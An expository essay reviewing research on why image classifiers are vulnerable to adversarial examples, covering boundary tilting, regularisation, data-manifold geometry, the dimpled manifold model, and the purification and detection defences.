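Szegedy and colleagues explained their "pockets" by an analogy with the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point on the line. Misclassified inputs might likewise be too improbable to turn up in a test set and still lie next to every image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and is wrong only on the rational numbers. It would pass any random test, but an attacker could fool it with an arbitrarily small change. The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule.

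The pocket theory also fits badly with what attackers find. Goodfellow and colleagues moved images steadily in one direction and found long unbroken stretches of misclassified inputs, rather than the scattered points the theory predicts. Transfer is also hard to explain, because there would be no reason for two separately trained networks to have pockets in the same places.

Their own explanation starts from a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x + b$, and picks the class by its sign. A perturbation $\eta$ changes this score by $w \cdot \eta$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score changes by

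$$\varepsilon |w_1| + \dots + \varepsilon |w_n| = \varepsilon m n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the product of $\varepsilon$, $m$ and the number of pixels is 0.78 for a 28×28 image and 40 for a 200×200 image. No pixel changes by more than 0.01 in either case, but the larger image has many more pixel changes to add up.

Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but engineers build them largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the fast gradient sign method, an attack designed for linear classifiers, to work on deep networks too. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it produced error rates of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a deep network. When both models misclassified an example made for the network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Much of the network's behaviour under attack evidently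 resembles that of a linear model.

### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin object that this calculation leaves out the score the attacker has to overcome, which is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the perturbation's effect relative to the score stays constant.

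To test this, they took the 3s and 7s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and enlarged them from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. They added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear classifier on each, with an error rate of 2.7% in both cases. Making the classifiers misclassify 99% of the digits took an $L_2$ perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both perturbations come to about 0.16 per pixel if spread evenly ($4.6/28$ and $31/200$), so fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

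They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images have 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all pixels in the right half equally, so an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary. A person would also place that image between the two classes. The classifier is linear and its input is high-dimensional, so these two properties can't be sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

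The objection is right about these two problems but not in general. Whether the score grows like $n$ depends on whether the weights line up with the image. If positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, the score grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, while the attacker chooses the sign of every change so that none of them cancel. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved that this happens in most standard networks before training. Engineers start the weights at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the signal steady from layer to layer, so the attacker's effect still grows, like $n \cdot 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$, though more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted.

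The pattern persisted after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information, and trained a network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability rose with $\sqrt{n}$. Strengthening adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it. Training may also explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no effect, since they had kept their digit classifiers from fitting the training data as closely as possible, and the weights stayed smooth. More pixels seem to allow a classifier to become more vulnerable, but how vulnerable it becomes depends on training.

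### From mirror images to an angle

Tanay and Griffin argue instead that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data. The images in a training set occupy only a thin part of pixel space. A boundary can separate the two classes perfectly within that part but run almost parallel to the data outside it, so a short step off the data is enough to cross the boundary.

To measure this, they reflect images in the boundary. Let a linear classifier have a weight vector $c$ of length 1, so that $d(x) = c \cdot x + c_0$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary. The mirror image of $x$ is

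$$m(x) = x - 2\,d(x)\,c,$$

the nearest input that the classifier puts in the other class with equal confidence. If mirroring a 3 produces something that people would call a 7, the classifier has responded sensibly. If the result still looks like a 3, it is an adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin count a classifier as free of adversarial examples only if reflection turns each class exactly into the other. This definition has no budget $\varepsilon$, which spares them from having to decide when a perturbation stops being small.

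The strength of the adversarial examples depends on the average image of each class, $i$ and $j$. A short distance from $i$ to its mirror image means that a small change suffices. A short distance from the mirror image to $j$ means that the change has produced a typical member of the other class. They combine the two as

$$s = \arctan \frac{\|j - m(i)\|}{\|i - m(i)\|},$$

which runs from 0 for the weakest adversarial examples to a right angle for the strongest.

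This formula reduces to something simpler. Put the origin halfway between the two averages, so that each is at a distance $R$ from it, and suppose that the boundary passes through the origin. The natural comparison is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between $i$ and $j$ at a right angle. Let $\delta$ be the angle between its weight vector and $c$. The average $i$ is then $R\cos\delta$ from the boundary, and $2R\cos\delta$ from its mirror image. Reflection keeps $m(i)$ at the distance $R$ from the origin, so $i$, $j$ and $m(i)$ lie on one circle with $i$ and $j$ at opposite ends of a diameter. By Thales' theorem the triangle has a right angle at $m(i)$, and its remaining side is $2R\sin\delta$. Therefore

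$$s = \arctan\frac{2R\sin\delta}{2R\cos\delta} = \delta.$$

The strength is just the deviation angle, meaning how far the classifier has turned away from the nearest-centroid classifier. (If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint, one class has stronger adversarial examples than the other.)

The measure describes only the average image of each class, and some images may be far closer to the boundary. It also treats the nearest-centroid classifier as the best case by convention, though reflection in that classifier's boundary only has to map one class's average onto the other's and need not turn one class into the other.

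### Tilting at almost no cost

A large angle would matter little if it ruined the classifier's accuracy, because training would then avoid it. Tanay and Griffin show that it need not. Suppose the data have two coordinates, both normally distributed around zero, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.000001 along the second. All the points then lie in a very thin horizontal strip. A boundary through the origin has the weight vector $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Tilting it from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the predicted class of a share

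$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan(0.001\tan\theta_2) - \arctan(0.001\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

of the points, where 0.001 is the ratio of the two standard deviations. For a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees the result is about 0.2%, so an accuracy test would barely register it.

The tilt helps an attacker by reducing the distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary, $\cos\theta$, from 0.99 to 0.16. The nearest point on the boundary is now (0.98, −0.15). To reach it, the attacker barely changes the coordinate in which the data vary but moves the other by more than 150 standard deviations. Random noise of the same size seldom causes a real image to be misclassified, because there are hundreds of possible directions and the noise is unlikely to point towards the boundary.

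This effect needs only two coordinates, so Tanay (2018) concludes in *Adversarial Examples, Explained* that high dimension is not necessary for adversarial examples either. But natural images vary little along many directions, such as fine patterns of alternating light and dark pixels. If the variance in some direction is zero, the boundary can tilt along it almost to a right angle without changing any prediction on the data.

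### Tilt types 0, 1 and 2

Tanay and Griffin derive their taxonomy from a plot of every linear classifier's deviation angle and error rate. The nearest-centroid classifier sits at angle zero, and they discard any classifier with a higher error rate. Classifiers that make fewer errors usually have to tilt away from it. A falling curve joins the classifiers with the smallest angle at each error rate, and it ends at what they call the label boundary, the classifier on the curve with the lowest possible error rate.

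- **Tilt type 0** covers adversarial examples against the nearest-centroid classifier itself. They exist because the classes are not mirror images of each other.
- **Tilt type 1** covers those against classifiers whose angle is no larger than that of the label boundary. On the curve, the extra vulnerability is the price of fewer errors.
- **Tilt type 2** covers those against classifiers that have tilted further than the label boundary. Some other classifier is at least as accurate and less vulnerable.

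The rule sorts classifiers, and an adversarial example takes the type of the classifier it was made against, so one altered image can belong to different types for different classifiers. The boundary between tilt types 1 and 2 depends on the lowest error rate that any linear classifier could reach, which has to be estimated for real data. A classifier that lies above the curve at a small angle counts as tilt type 1 even though a better choice exists.

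### Seven classifiers for 3s and 7s

In linear classifiers, overfitting tilts the boundary further than accuracy requires. A few unusual training images lie on the wrong side, and the classifier can get them right by using a faint pattern that happens to separate them.

Regularisation counteracts this by penalising large weights. In $L_2$ regularisation, also known as weight decay, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It isn't obvious why this should affect an angle, since halving every weight and the constant $b$ leaves the boundary where it was. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain it through the loss. The score equals the length of the weight vector times the distance to the boundary, so with labels $y = \pm 1$ a typical loss is

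$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-\|w\|\,y\,d(x)}\big).$$

If $\|w\|$ is large, images on the correct side of the boundary contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on the few on the wrong side. If $\|w\|$ is small, the loss is close to a straight line, $\ln 2 - \tfrac12\|w\|\,y\,d(x)$, and every image contributes. Training then maximises the average distance to the boundary, which for two equally large classes is $\tfrac12\|j-i\|\cos\delta$. This is greatest at $\delta = 0$, which gives the nearest-centroid classifier.

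The 2016 experiments used support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers fitted to leave a wide margin between two classes. A parameter $C$ sets how heavily training errors are penalised, so a low $C$ means strong regularisation. Tanay and Griffin trained seven SVMs on the 3s and 7s, each with ten times the $C$ of the one before. The deviation angle rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of $C$, from 0.048 of a right angle (about 4 degrees) to 0.92 (about 83 degrees).

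| Value of $C$ | Tilt type | Errors | Weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0 | High | Close to the average 3 minus the average 7 |
| $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-2}$ | 1 | Test error falls, and is lowest at $10^{-2}$ | Mostly broad, smooth patterns |
| $10^{-1}$, 1, 10 | 2 | Training error approaches zero, test error rises | Looks like random noise |

They then split the directions of pixel space into 27 groups by how much the images vary along them. The classifiers with tilt types 0 and 1 relied mainly on high-variance directions, and the overfitted ones relied more on low-variance directions. None tilted along directions in which the images don't vary at all. Such a tilt neither improves nor worsens the fit to the training images, so overfitting gives no reason for it.

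The classification problem with black and white half-images confirms the cause more directly. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A regularised SVM left most of the resulting errors uncorrected, and its boundary tilted by 0.032 of a right angle. An SVM without regularisation fitted every noisy image, and its boundary tilted by 0.97 of a right angle. The perturbations in its adversarial examples were faint, fine-grained and meaningless, like those that fool deep networks on photographs. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues had needed clearly visible changes to fool linear classifiers on MNIST, and those changes looked roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7.

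Not every gain from regularisation is evidence of tilt type 2. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on all ten digits with increasing weight decay. The average distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, but the test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. Each increase in robustness came with a loss of accuracy, as it does along the curve for tilt type 1.

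### Why rescaling the pixels undid the protection

Engineers often rescale images before training. Pixelwise normalisation divides each pixel by its standard deviation over the training set. Whitening first rotates the data so that its main directions of variation become the axes, then rescales each axis to the same variance. Tanay and Griffin applied each method to the 3s and 7s and chose the regularisation that performed best. The test errors were low, at 1.2% and 1.5%, but the deviation angles were 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle.

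The penalty had applied to the weights on the rescaled pixels, when it should have applied to those on the original pixels, which the attacker changes. If a pixel near the edge of the image has a standard deviation of 0.001, normalisation multiplies its values by 1,000, so a weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel equals a weight of 1,000 on the original. The penalty is the same as for a weight of 1 on a pixel in the middle of the digit, but the classifier is extremely sensitive to changes in the original edge pixel. With pixelwise normalisation, Tanay and Griffin could change the class by altering pixels that were not part of the digit.

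Whitening was worse still, because rounding errors had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none. Whitening enlarged this variance until it dominated the classifier. An $L_2$ change of around $10^{-18}$ was then enough to produce an adversarial example, and random noise of that size would work as well. Setting a minimum variance before rescaling avoids the extreme case.

These two classifiers also show how hard the taxonomy is to apply. Tanay and Griffin treat the classifiers' adversarial examples as tilt type 2, which requires that a less tilted boundary would perform just as well, but rescaling had slightly improved test performance. The requirement is very plausibly met for whitening, where the tilt came from rounding errors. It is less certain for normalisation, because the faint pixels may have carried some real information.

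### Are deep networks overfitted in the same way?

Tanay and Griffin conjectured from the resemblance between perturbations that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilt type 2. If so, better regularisation should remove the vulnerability without reducing accuracy. They did not know how to regularise a deep network adequately, or whether it was possible.

The definition must be adapted for neural networks because a network's boundary bends and so has no single deviation angle. Tanay acknowledges that the simple picture does not apply to modern deep networks. The comparison behind tilt type 2 still applies, since we can ask whether a less vulnerable network could be equally accurate. Most of the tests described here date from 2018 to 2020, and their results are mixed.

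The most favourable evidence for regularisation as a defence comes from Tanay and Griffin themselves. They trained LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, with weight decay of 0.0001 and again with 0.1. The more strongly regularised version made fewer test errors, 1.2% against 1.6%, and fooling it took larger perturbations that made more sense to a human observer. Robustness and accuracy improved together, as expected if the weaker penalty had caused type 2 tilt. Goodfellow and colleagues got worse results in another digit network with a related penalty on the absolute size of the weights. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its own training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Tanay and Griffin also report that weight decay seemed to help less as networks became more non-linear.

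Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, nevertheless maintained that most adversarial examples seen in practice are of tilt type 2. They used strong weight decay on the linear classifier of 3s and 7s that Goodfellow and colleagues had attacked, and started it from the average 3 minus the average 7. This cut its error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 99% to 59%, but raised its error rate on clean images from 1.6% to 4%. They considered this a good trade-off, and it may well be, but tilt type 1 is defined by such a trade-off. If the whole tilt had been of type 2, removing it would not have increased errors on clean images.

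Experiments on larger networks point to a mixture. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, among large networks undergoing adversarial training, those with weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.0002 could match the clean accuracy of those with 0.0005, but were less robust. Some of their vulnerability could therefore have been avoided without losing accuracy.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the opposite pattern late in ordinary training. Test accuracy kept improving while robustness deteriorated badly, and the network had to become considerably more sensitive to its input to gain the last few points of accuracy. One could still call this overfitting, since the loss on test images rose over the same period and stopping early made the networks less vulnerable, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat. The researchers also found that strengthening adversarial training beyond a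 certain point made accuracy fall rapidly, even though many of the remaining adversarial examples were still invisible to people.

Transfer between networks also tests the overfitting account. If a network's boundary tilts to fit oddities of its own training images, the boundary of a network trained on different images should tilt in other directions. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two halves and trained three small networks. Examples made for one network, and enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, caused 98% errors in a network of another design trained on the same half. They caused 43% errors in a network trained on the other half, while random noise of that size caused less than 3%. The drop from 98% to 43% fits the overfitting account, but the remaining 43% does not, because the two networks shared no training images.

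Overfitting therefore seems to explain only part of the vulnerability of deep networks. Some of the faint patterns along which their decision boundaries tilt may be non-robust features, which also help to predict the label in new images.

### What to do about each tilt type

Tilt type 2 is the easiest to correct, at least in a linear classifier. The engineer increases regularisation until the test error stops falling, and applies the penalty to the pixel values that the attacker can change. This improves both accuracy and robustness. The same procedure can also diagnose this tilt in a network, because any robustness gained without losing clean accuracy came from removing tilt that was unnecessary for accuracy.

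For tilt type 1, regularisation only trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. How many extra errors are acceptable for a given gain in robustness depends on how often the system will face an attacker. For tilt type 0, more regularisation can't help, since the classifier already has the smallest possible angle. Tanay and Griffin attribute both types to the limited expressiveness of linear models, so avoiding them requires a model whose boundary can bend around the data. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argue that a linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still produce different outputs for different images, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. Ordinary training doesn't push the network to do this, so they add adversarial training.

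Galloway and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier under an $L_2$ budget, adversarial training differs from weight decay by leaving the scale of the loss unchanged. It replaces the distance $y\,d(x)$ with $y\,d(x) - \varepsilon$, as though every image were $\varepsilon$ closer to the boundary. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this enforces a wider margin. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds the distance from an image to even the best boundary, the altered image belongs on the other side, and training on its original label does harm.

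They also found that the protection from adversarial training can be narrow. Training under $L_\infty$ brought their linear digit classifier to 71% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.25, compared with 41% for weight decay. Clean accuracy was about 96% in both cases. But an attacker could reduce the adversarially trained classifier to guessing by setting about twenty well-chosen pixels to white. The classifier trained with weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks.

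Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training of deep networks works by removing the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance. They trained small networks on two clusters of points in the plane and found that adversarial training straightened the boundary, with stronger attacks straightening it more. They could not observe the boundary directly on real images, so they measured how far adversarial examples lay from an approximation of the data manifold. The examples lay closer to it after adversarial training.

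## Sorting by position on or off the data manifold

Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers became vulnerable because their decision boundaries tilted along directions in which the images hardly vary. For deep networks, researchers usually picture natural images as a curved surface in pixel space and ask whether an adversarial example lies on or off that surface.

A program can take a 28×28-pixel image of a capital A in one font and shift it sideways or up and down, shear it in two ways, enlarge it and rotate it. Six numbers describe these changes and determine all 784 pixel values, so the possible images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space. Such a surface is a manifold, meaning that any small piece of it looks flat even if the whole curves. The manifold assumption is that photographs and handwriting also lie on such surfaces, although nobody can list the numbers that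 determine them. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, say more cautiously that the data tend to lie near a manifold. Camera noise alone would move a photograph slightly off any thin surface, so being "on" the manifold is partly a matter of degree.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, using a synthetic dataset of concentric spheres. Such examples don't fit the simple explanation suggested by the manifold assumption, which is that attacks work by moving inputs off the manifold, where training on natural images doesn't constrain the network's outputs.

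### Searching along the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, set out to separate the two kinds. Let $p$ be the distribution of natural images and their labels, and let $\tilde{x}$ be an altered version of an image $x$ with label $y$. They call $\tilde{x}$ an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'.$$

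The classifier must misclassify $\tilde{x}$, and $y$ must remain the most probable true label. If an attacker alters a handwritten 5 until it is more likely to be a 6, the result doesn't count as an adversarial example. The second condition also keeps $\tilde{x}$ on the manifold, because the probabilities are undefined where natural images never occur. The definition doesn't limit how much the pixels can change.

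To find such examples, Stutz and colleagues used a generative model with two parts. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers $z$, its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The attacker leaves the pixels alone and changes the code:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big).$$

This is the same kind of gradient search as PGD, with a budget of $\eta = 0.3$ for each latent coordinate. Every candidate comes out of the decoder, so it lies on the manifold to the extent that the decoder has learned it.

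Keeping the true label takes more care, since a small change to the code can turn one character into another. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a separate generative model for each class, reasoning that a decoder trained only on 5s will produce only 5s. They also tried one model for all classes with a smaller budget of 0.1, but the search still crossed into other classes too often, and training on the examples it found slightly lowered accuracy.

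### Letters, digits, clothes and faces

Nobody knows the true manifold of most datasets, so Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by up to 90 degrees either way. The program that draws the letters serves as a perfect decoder. They had to approximate the manifold for their other three datasets, EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the network classified as male or female).

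Stutz and colleagues first used PGD to make ordinary adversarial examples with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. For each one on FONTS, they searched for the nearest image on the manifold, keeping the font and letter fixed. The nearest image was almost always the original, which implies that the perturbations had left the manifold at roughly a right angle. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by a flat space through 50 similar images, and the perturbations were again almost at right angles to it.

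A random perturbation would make nearly the same angle with the manifold. If the manifold has six dimensions out of 784, a random direction has only about $\sqrt{6/784} \approx 9\%$ of its length along the manifold, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The measured angle is therefore weak evidence that attacks favour directions off the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues' theoretical argument is more persuasive. Suppose the classifier is right, and equally confident, about all the natural images near $x$. The loss then doesn't change along the manifold, so $\nabla_x L \cdot v = 0$ for every direction $v$ that lies in it. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient has to leave the manifold. The argument fails near images the classifier barely gets right, because the loss there changes from one natural image to the next.

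On-manifold adversarial examples existed but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The on-manifold changes rotated or sheared letters in FONTS, removed the tail of an 8 in EMNIST, and removed the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary perturbations looked like noise. Most of the altered CelebA faces were unrealistic because the generative model was not good enough.

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports the opposite ranking, with approximately on-manifold examples fooling networks more often than off-manifold ones. Such comparisons depend on how much each attack is allowed to change, and there is no fixed conversion between a limit on changes to latent codes and a limit on changes to pixels. In any case, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, if on-manifold adversarial examples exist at all, leaving the manifold can't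 fully explain adversarial examples.

### What more training data changes

The two kinds responded very differently to the amount of training data. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. The success rate of on-manifold attacks fell as the test error fell. The link was close on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning good performance on new images. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set, but the attacker finds it by searching.

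The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. But with one type of network, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every training size, so its success rate couldn't show whether the network had become slightly more or less robust. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbation, which has no such ceiling, and came to the same conclusion.

A much larger synthetic experiment supports the distinction. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) trained a model on 66 million computer-generated images, again with a known generating process. The model's remaining errors on new images were mostly close to the true class boundary, where the task is objectively difficult. Ordinary adversarial examples were still common, but restricting the search to the manifold made the attack over 90% less effective, and the few images that remained vulnerable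 were also harder for people to classify. Adding small perturbations to the training data had a similarly large effect. The paper warns that these results get harder to achieve as the number of dimensions grows.

Stutz and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. In addition to its actual task, the network has to learn to ignore noise-like patterns that never occur in natural images. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of a normally trained one. They take this as evidence that a model can be both robust and accurate with enough training data.

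I would not expect that factor to carry over to photographs, and nothing in the experiments tests whether it does.

The networks were small, mostly with three or four convolutional layers, and most of the images were only 28×28 pixels. The claim that more data doesn't harm robustness also holds only for a fixed design and training method, since Stutz and colleagues accept that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness differs between networks. For every dataset except FONTS, statements about the manifold are about an approximation of it.

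### How many ways lead off the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be easy to fool. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the pixel space has $d$, the codimension $d-k$ is the number of independent directions that lead off the manifold. To withstand every perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold, and this tube has $d$ dimensions even if the manifold has only a few.

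Adversarial training protects a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that for a fixed number of images, the share of the tube inside these balls shrinks to nothing as the codimension grows. For a two-dimensional manifold with area $A$ and $N$ training images, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{share of the tube covered} \;\le\; \frac{2\pi}{d}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2 N}{A}.$$

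One of their test datasets consists of two parallel squares, one for each class, with sides of length 20 and a distance of 2 between them. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the balls around 450 evenly spaced training points cover both squares. The total area is 800, so the bound is about $3.5/d$. In 10 dimensions the balls fill at most 35% of the tube, and in 100 dimensions at most 3.5%. The training points are just as dense on the squares in 100 dimensions as in 10, but the balls miss nearly all of the space around the squares.

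Experiments on the squares supported this. After adversarial training with a budget of 1, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell still found adversarial examples well within the budget, and the perturbations needed became smaller as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 points helped but did not solve the problem. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors with 450 points. The region closest to a given training point extends far off the manifold, so it covers the parts of the tube that the balls miss. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension $k$, guaranteeing robustness with balls takes at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training points as guaranteeing it with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is over 1,000 times as many for $k = 20$.

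The proof assumes that a network can do anything outside the balls. Real networks are smoother, so adversarial training usually protects more than the bound guarantees. The advantage of nearest neighbours also shrinks on real images. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier got 78% of images right at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, but the attack had targeted a different model, and no classifier could reach 78% against every change that such a large budget allows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier with an attack written for it, though some of the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class to people too.

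A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), applied the idea by replacing the balls used in adversarial training with Voronoi cells, each containing all the points closer to one training image than to any other. The results were the best at the time on MNIST and competitive on CIFAR-10.

### The dimpled manifold

Codimension explains why there is so much unprotected space near the data, but not why the decision boundary runs through it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an answer in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Natural images can be pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with patches of cats and patches of guacamole. In their simulations, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect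 between the patches.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* pictures the data manifold as a horizontal sheet and divides training into two phases. The decision boundary starts in a random position, and each correction pushes it towards the images it has on the wrong side, whether it is above or below them. After a few rounds it lies close to the sheet. In the slower second phase, training adds shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's confidence changes steeply in the vertical direction, and this steepness also lets a tiny perturbation change the label. When an attacker gets a cat image labelled as guacamole, it doesn't look like guacamole because the attacker has moved it up or down, while the real guacamole images are far away across the sheet. Within a small patch, the dimpled boundary resembles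 Tanay and Griffin's tilted one.

On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. An attacker then has to go further to cross the boundary vertically, so moving along the sheet becomes relatively more attractive. This would explain why perturbations against robust networks often resemble the target class. Deeper dimples also need sharper bends, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

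Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two and three dimensions. For a large network on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from the test images to the boundary dropped in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. They also approximated the manifolds of three image datasets with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and compared ordinary PGD with a version restricted to the manifold.

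| Dataset | Length of perturbation ÷ its length along the manifold | Same ratio for a random direction | Distance needed along the manifold ÷ distance needed by ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

The last column shows that attacks that stay on the manifold have to go about four to six times as far. An attack restricted to off-manifold directions needed at most 3% more distance than ordinary PGD. Perturbations along the manifold also made more sense to people. To turn an 8 into a 2, the attack tried to open the loops of the 8, and to turn a plane into a ship, it coloured the grass blue.

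The comparison with random directions is a problem for the dimpled manifold model. If networks had developed especially steep slopes off the manifold, adversarial perturbations should point off it more than random ones do. They did so on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST and ImageNet a larger share of the perturbation lay along the manifold than chance would give. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge the MNIST result and suggest that it arises because even a linear classifier does well on that dataset. The simpler explanation, which doesn't require dimples, is Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's point that perturbations leave the manifold mainly because most directions do.

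The approximate manifolds are also coarse compared with the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstruction was an average $L_2$ distance of 7.88 from the original image, while ordinary PGD needed a distance of only about 0.3. The test therefore relies on the approximation's local directions being roughly right, which they may be. Finally, the model doesn't yet explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on the same data would both have decision boundaries close to the same manifold, but one boundary might pass above a given cat image and the other below it. Shamir and colleagues leave this as their main open problem and hope that the manifold's common shape will help to solve it.

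### Defences on the manifold

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, they can be reduced in the same ways, starting with more training data. Where data are scarce, Stutz and colleagues recommend on-manifold adversarial training. Each training step searches a generative model's latent space for a version of the image that the network gets wrong, then trains the network on it with the original label. This raised accuracy considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely vanished on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative model matched the data less well.

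An engineer who knows which changes preserve the label does not need a generative model. Stutz and colleagues searched for the most damaging shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image and trained on the results. This restored the gain on Fashion-MNIST and worked better than choosing the transformations at random. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) models the manifold mathematically, without autoencoders, to produce altered images whose changes people can interpret. But in Stutz and colleagues' experiments, training on the manifold did not improve robustness to ordinary attacks, so a system that faces real attackers would need a second defence.

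### Purification

A defender can try to move an off-manifold example back onto the manifold, which is called purification. Early versions use a generative model to find the natural-looking image closest to the input, then classify that image instead. More recent versions use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds enough random noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise.

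Even a perfect purifier would leave on-manifold adversarial examples unchanged, because they already lie on the manifold. Real purifiers are also vulnerable because an attacker can treat the purifier and classifier as one model and search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong after purification. Diffusion purifiers obscure the gradient through long computations and added noise, and some early evaluations used approximate gradients or too few random draws. Re-evaluations that computed the gradients more accurately and averaged over the noise have generally found much less robustness than the original papers reported, though often more than an undefended network has.

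### Detection

A detector rejects an input that looks unnatural rather than modifying it. It can't use the distances that Stutz and colleagues measured, because calculating them requires both the original image and the altered one, and a detector has only the input. It needs some property that separates adversarial examples from natural images in general.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten proposed detectors in 2017 and got past all of them. Several had worked well against standard attacks, but the properties they relied on turned out not to be inherent in adversarial examples. If a detector gives an input $x'$ a suspicion score $D(x')$, an attacker who knows about it can maximise

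$$L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, D(x'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight to put on avoiding detection. The search then looks for a perturbation that fools the classifier and the detector together. Being off the manifold doesn't guarantee detection, since the attacker has a great many directions to choose from and the detector has to recognise all of them.

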